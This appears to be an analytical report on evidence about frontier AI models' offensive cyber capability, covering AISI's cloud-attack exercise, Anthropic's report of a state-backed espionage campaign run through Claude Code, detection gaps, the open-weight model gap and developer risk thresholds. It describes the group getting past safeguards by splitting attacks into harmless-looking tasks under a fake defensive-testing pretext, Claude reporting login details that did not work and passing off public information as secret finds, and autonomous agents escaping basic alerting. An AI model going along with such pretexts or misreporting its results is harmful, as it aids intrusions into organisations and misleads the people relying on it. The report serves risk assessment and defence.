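Irregular has tested a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each of Irregular's FrontierCyber tasks has a goal that evaluators can verify, but no planted weakness or prepared route. Astra failed most of the harder challenges, but its successes can't be due to mistakes by range builders. The tasks test products, so they don't show how Astra would move through the network of a company that uses those products.

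AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, a case study from July 2026, covers attacks on the cloud services missing from Zero Energy. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to attack a staging copy of the institute's research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The copy was separate from the live platform and contained no real data, but the weaknesses the staff found applied to both. The simulated attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine and tried to reach other researchers' data or steal login details.

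One model found a five-step attack on AISI's research platform, using less than £150 worth of tokens. With it, an ordinary user could have reached other people's work without any action by the victims. AISI's engineers had not known about the underlying flaw and thought a routine review was unlikely to find it. Because they had built the platform for research, the result is better evidence that models can find the mistakes people make in real systems than a result from a cyber range would be. The attack still requires a legitimate user's access.

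The exercise also showed that false leads take a lot of work to rule out. AISI got the most reports of "high" and "critical" flaws when it asked a model only to read the platform's source code, but many of the flaws were less serious than the model rated them or impossible to exploit. This method was the easiest to start, but it took the most staff time because experienced engineers had to sort through the reports. An outside attacker would have to sort through them too, and might set off an alarm by trying each one on a live system.

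### Getting in without being stopped

Zero Energy is poor evidence about initial access, since a router error let the agents reach internal systems from the start. The accidental attacks in 2026 are better evidence, because agents got into real organisations through weak passwords and exposed login details without anyone giving them initial access.

Deliberate attackers have also used AI against real organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes a group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Human operators chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in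 each operation, and Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

A range can't show how often attacks succeed against organisations that didn't volunteer for a test. Anthropic's case gives a rough idea, but its low success rate comes from a model that is now more than a year old, so it is a poor guide to what the Astra models would do. The case also shows that an attacker needs some kind of verifier. Claude sometimes reported login details that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its output.

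Outsiders have to rely heavily on Anthropic's account because the company did not name the targets or publish technical traces that other security teams could look for.

The evidence on detection is more limited. Haigh says the Zero Energy results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. In AISI's cloud exercise, the staging copy had the same detection systems as the live platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced system detected repeated attempts to take on other accounts' permissions and unexpected network traffic. An organisation with only the basic system might not have known about the attack until its data was gone.

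An alert also has to reach someone who acts on it. AISI doesn't report how long its staff would have taken to stop an unannounced attack. In the university study, the IT staff knew about the tests and approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have interrupted. Neither study shows whether an agent can finish an attack before defenders shut it out.

In the espionage campaign, Anthropic noticed the suspicious activity on its own service. It then investigated for about ten days, banning accounts and notifying victims as it went. The company that runs a model can therefore detect an attack even if the victim doesn't. This obstacle is absent from tests on an isolated range with the safeguards off, and from attacks that use a downloaded model.

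### Access to the model

OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy results by pointing out that AISI had tested a pre-release version. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report, the company said it had released the model with stricter safeguards against riskier cyber requests and that users needed extra vetting for wider access. These measures should stop many would-be attackers, but they don't change what the model could do for someone who gets past them.

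The espionage group got past Claude's safeguards in 2025 by splitting its attacks into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and telling Claude that it worked for a security company doing defensive tests. Safeguards may have improved since then, but the case shows that a determined group can work around them.

Attackers may not need to do so for much longer. AISI found that two leading open-weight models (those anyone can download), GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

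GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. A gap of four to seven months would put a comparable open model between January and April 2027, and the older gap would put it between March and July. Both ranges fit Haigh's forecast of open models with similar cyber capabilities during 2027.

The estimate assumes that the gap will be the same for a new kind of skill. AISI measured the gap before it had seen any model do the experimental research that the Astra models did at Zero Energy, and open models may take longer to match that. Once an open model does, its users can remove its refusals, and no company will monitor their requests.

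### Who would want to

The premise about intent has the best support. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their operations. Governments and criminals were breaking into networks long before they had language models, so they already have a motive to use the models for attacks.

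Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November 2026 that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure and was best placed to do so. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* adds that China has repeatedly denied similar accusations. The NCSC also thinks it highly likely that AI-enabled ransomware (malicious software that locks up data for payment) will hit that infrastructure by 2028. These are intelligence assessments, and most of the evidence for them isn't public.

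Press reports of recent attacks call for more caution. The Jakarta Post reports that separate AI-assisted attacks targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget calls the hack of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions AI-powered, but according to TRT Haber the government had not yet said who was behind it. "AI-assisted" can mean anything from a better-written phishing email to an autonomous intrusion. The reports suggest that attackers are willing to use AI, but not that AI could have carried out the attacks alone.

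### The National Cyber Security Centre's reading

Haigh published his response to the Zero Energy results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the same day as AISI's post. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. But he warned against assuming that AI can reliably defeat any hardened organisation.

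The two statements are compatible, because the first is about whether a model would succeed against any well-protected organisation an attacker might choose, and the second is about some of the many that are less well protected. Haigh doesn't give a figure for the share, and his estimate is an expert judgement rather than a measurement. But even a small share could be serious. If a model could compromise only 2% of networks, an attacker who tried 100 at random would have an 87% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If each attempt cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run at Zero Energy, all 100 would cost $16,800.

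Help Net Security reports that Haigh therefore wants organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, because it is probably out of date. He also wants them to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor. Until they do, he wants them to assume that someone may already have compromised them.

An organisation that follows this advice will benefit even if autonomous attacks turn out to be rarer than Haigh expects, because the same measures protect against human intruders. The case for acting would be weaker if the measures were expensive and useful only against AI.

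Horne puts less emphasis on new techniques than AISI does. He says AI makes it possible to find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a far greater scale, but has not invented new ways to attack. At Zero Energy, the agents did devise their own techniques, because the easy routes were closed. Horne's concern is probably more urgent for most organisations, since an attacker who can get in with an old password has no reason to develop a new technique.

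### How companies turn scores into decisions

A company with a new model has to decide what protections it needs before anyone knows how attackers would use it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does this with two main levels of cyber capability:

| Level | What the model can do | When OpenAI requires safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Develop working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites | Before release |
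| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal | During development as well |

Neither level is a test score, so OpenAI has to judge whether its test results amount to the capability described. In December 2025, it said that GPT-5 had scored 27% on a CTF challenge and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76% a few months later. A CTF score can't show that a model can help with a stealthy intrusion into a company. OpenAI still decided to plan as though each new model would reach High, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. This was a reasonable precaution because safeguards take time to build.

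OpenAI rated its models up to GPT-5.6 Sol at High, then rated GPT-6 Astra at Critical in September 2026. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, the browser-engine benchmark, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the solutions, so it built an internal version from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. On that version, Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than Sol did and used far fewer tokens. While doing so, Astra found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and used them in an attack. Experts also tested the model against a hardened browser and operating system.

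These results support the first half of the Critical definition. Finding unknown flaws in a widely used browser engine is very strong evidence of skill. But the definition requires success against "many" critical systems, and Astra's failure on all of Irregular's Elite challenges suggests it can't yet break some of them. Zero Energy fits the second half better, because AISI gave the agents a goal without hints and they devised their own attacks. CursDeGuvernare writes that the agents' behaviour there supports OpenAI's assessment that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold.

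OpenAI was right not to wait for complete proof. If it underestimated a model, it might not protect the model well enough, and an attack could be the clearest evidence of the mistake. Overestimating a model would mostly cause delay and restrict access. But OpenAI writes the definitions, runs many of the tests and makes the final decision, so outside results such as AISI's are an important check on its judgement.

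A threshold doesn't show which part of an attack has become easier. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, by Rodriguez and colleagues, is better suited to that. Evaluators test models on the stages of representative attacks that take the most resources, and estimate how much AI reduces the resources needed.

In this invented example, two models help with different stages of the same attack:

| Stage | Cost without AI | Cost with model A | Cost with model B |
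| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | $2,000 | $2,000 | $200 |
| Developing the exploit | $50,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Evading detection | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Keeping access | $8,000 | $8,000 | $800 |
| Total | $80,000 | $35,000 | $71,000 |

Model A reduces the cost of one stage by 90%, which saves the attacker $45,000. Model B reduces the cost of two stages by 90% but saves only $9,000. A developer deciding where to add safeguards should therefore worry more about A, even though B would look more dangerous if evaluators counted the stages. When an attacker uses A, evading detection accounts for 57% of the attacker's costs, so better monitoring is a good investment for defenders.

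The main difficulty is getting realistic costs. AISI's figure of $168 for a median run at Zero Energy covers the model's tokens, but not the cost of gaining a foothold in the network, getting around the safeguards or having a person check the agent's claims. Evaluators would need to estimate all of these costs to know how much cheaper the whole attack had become.
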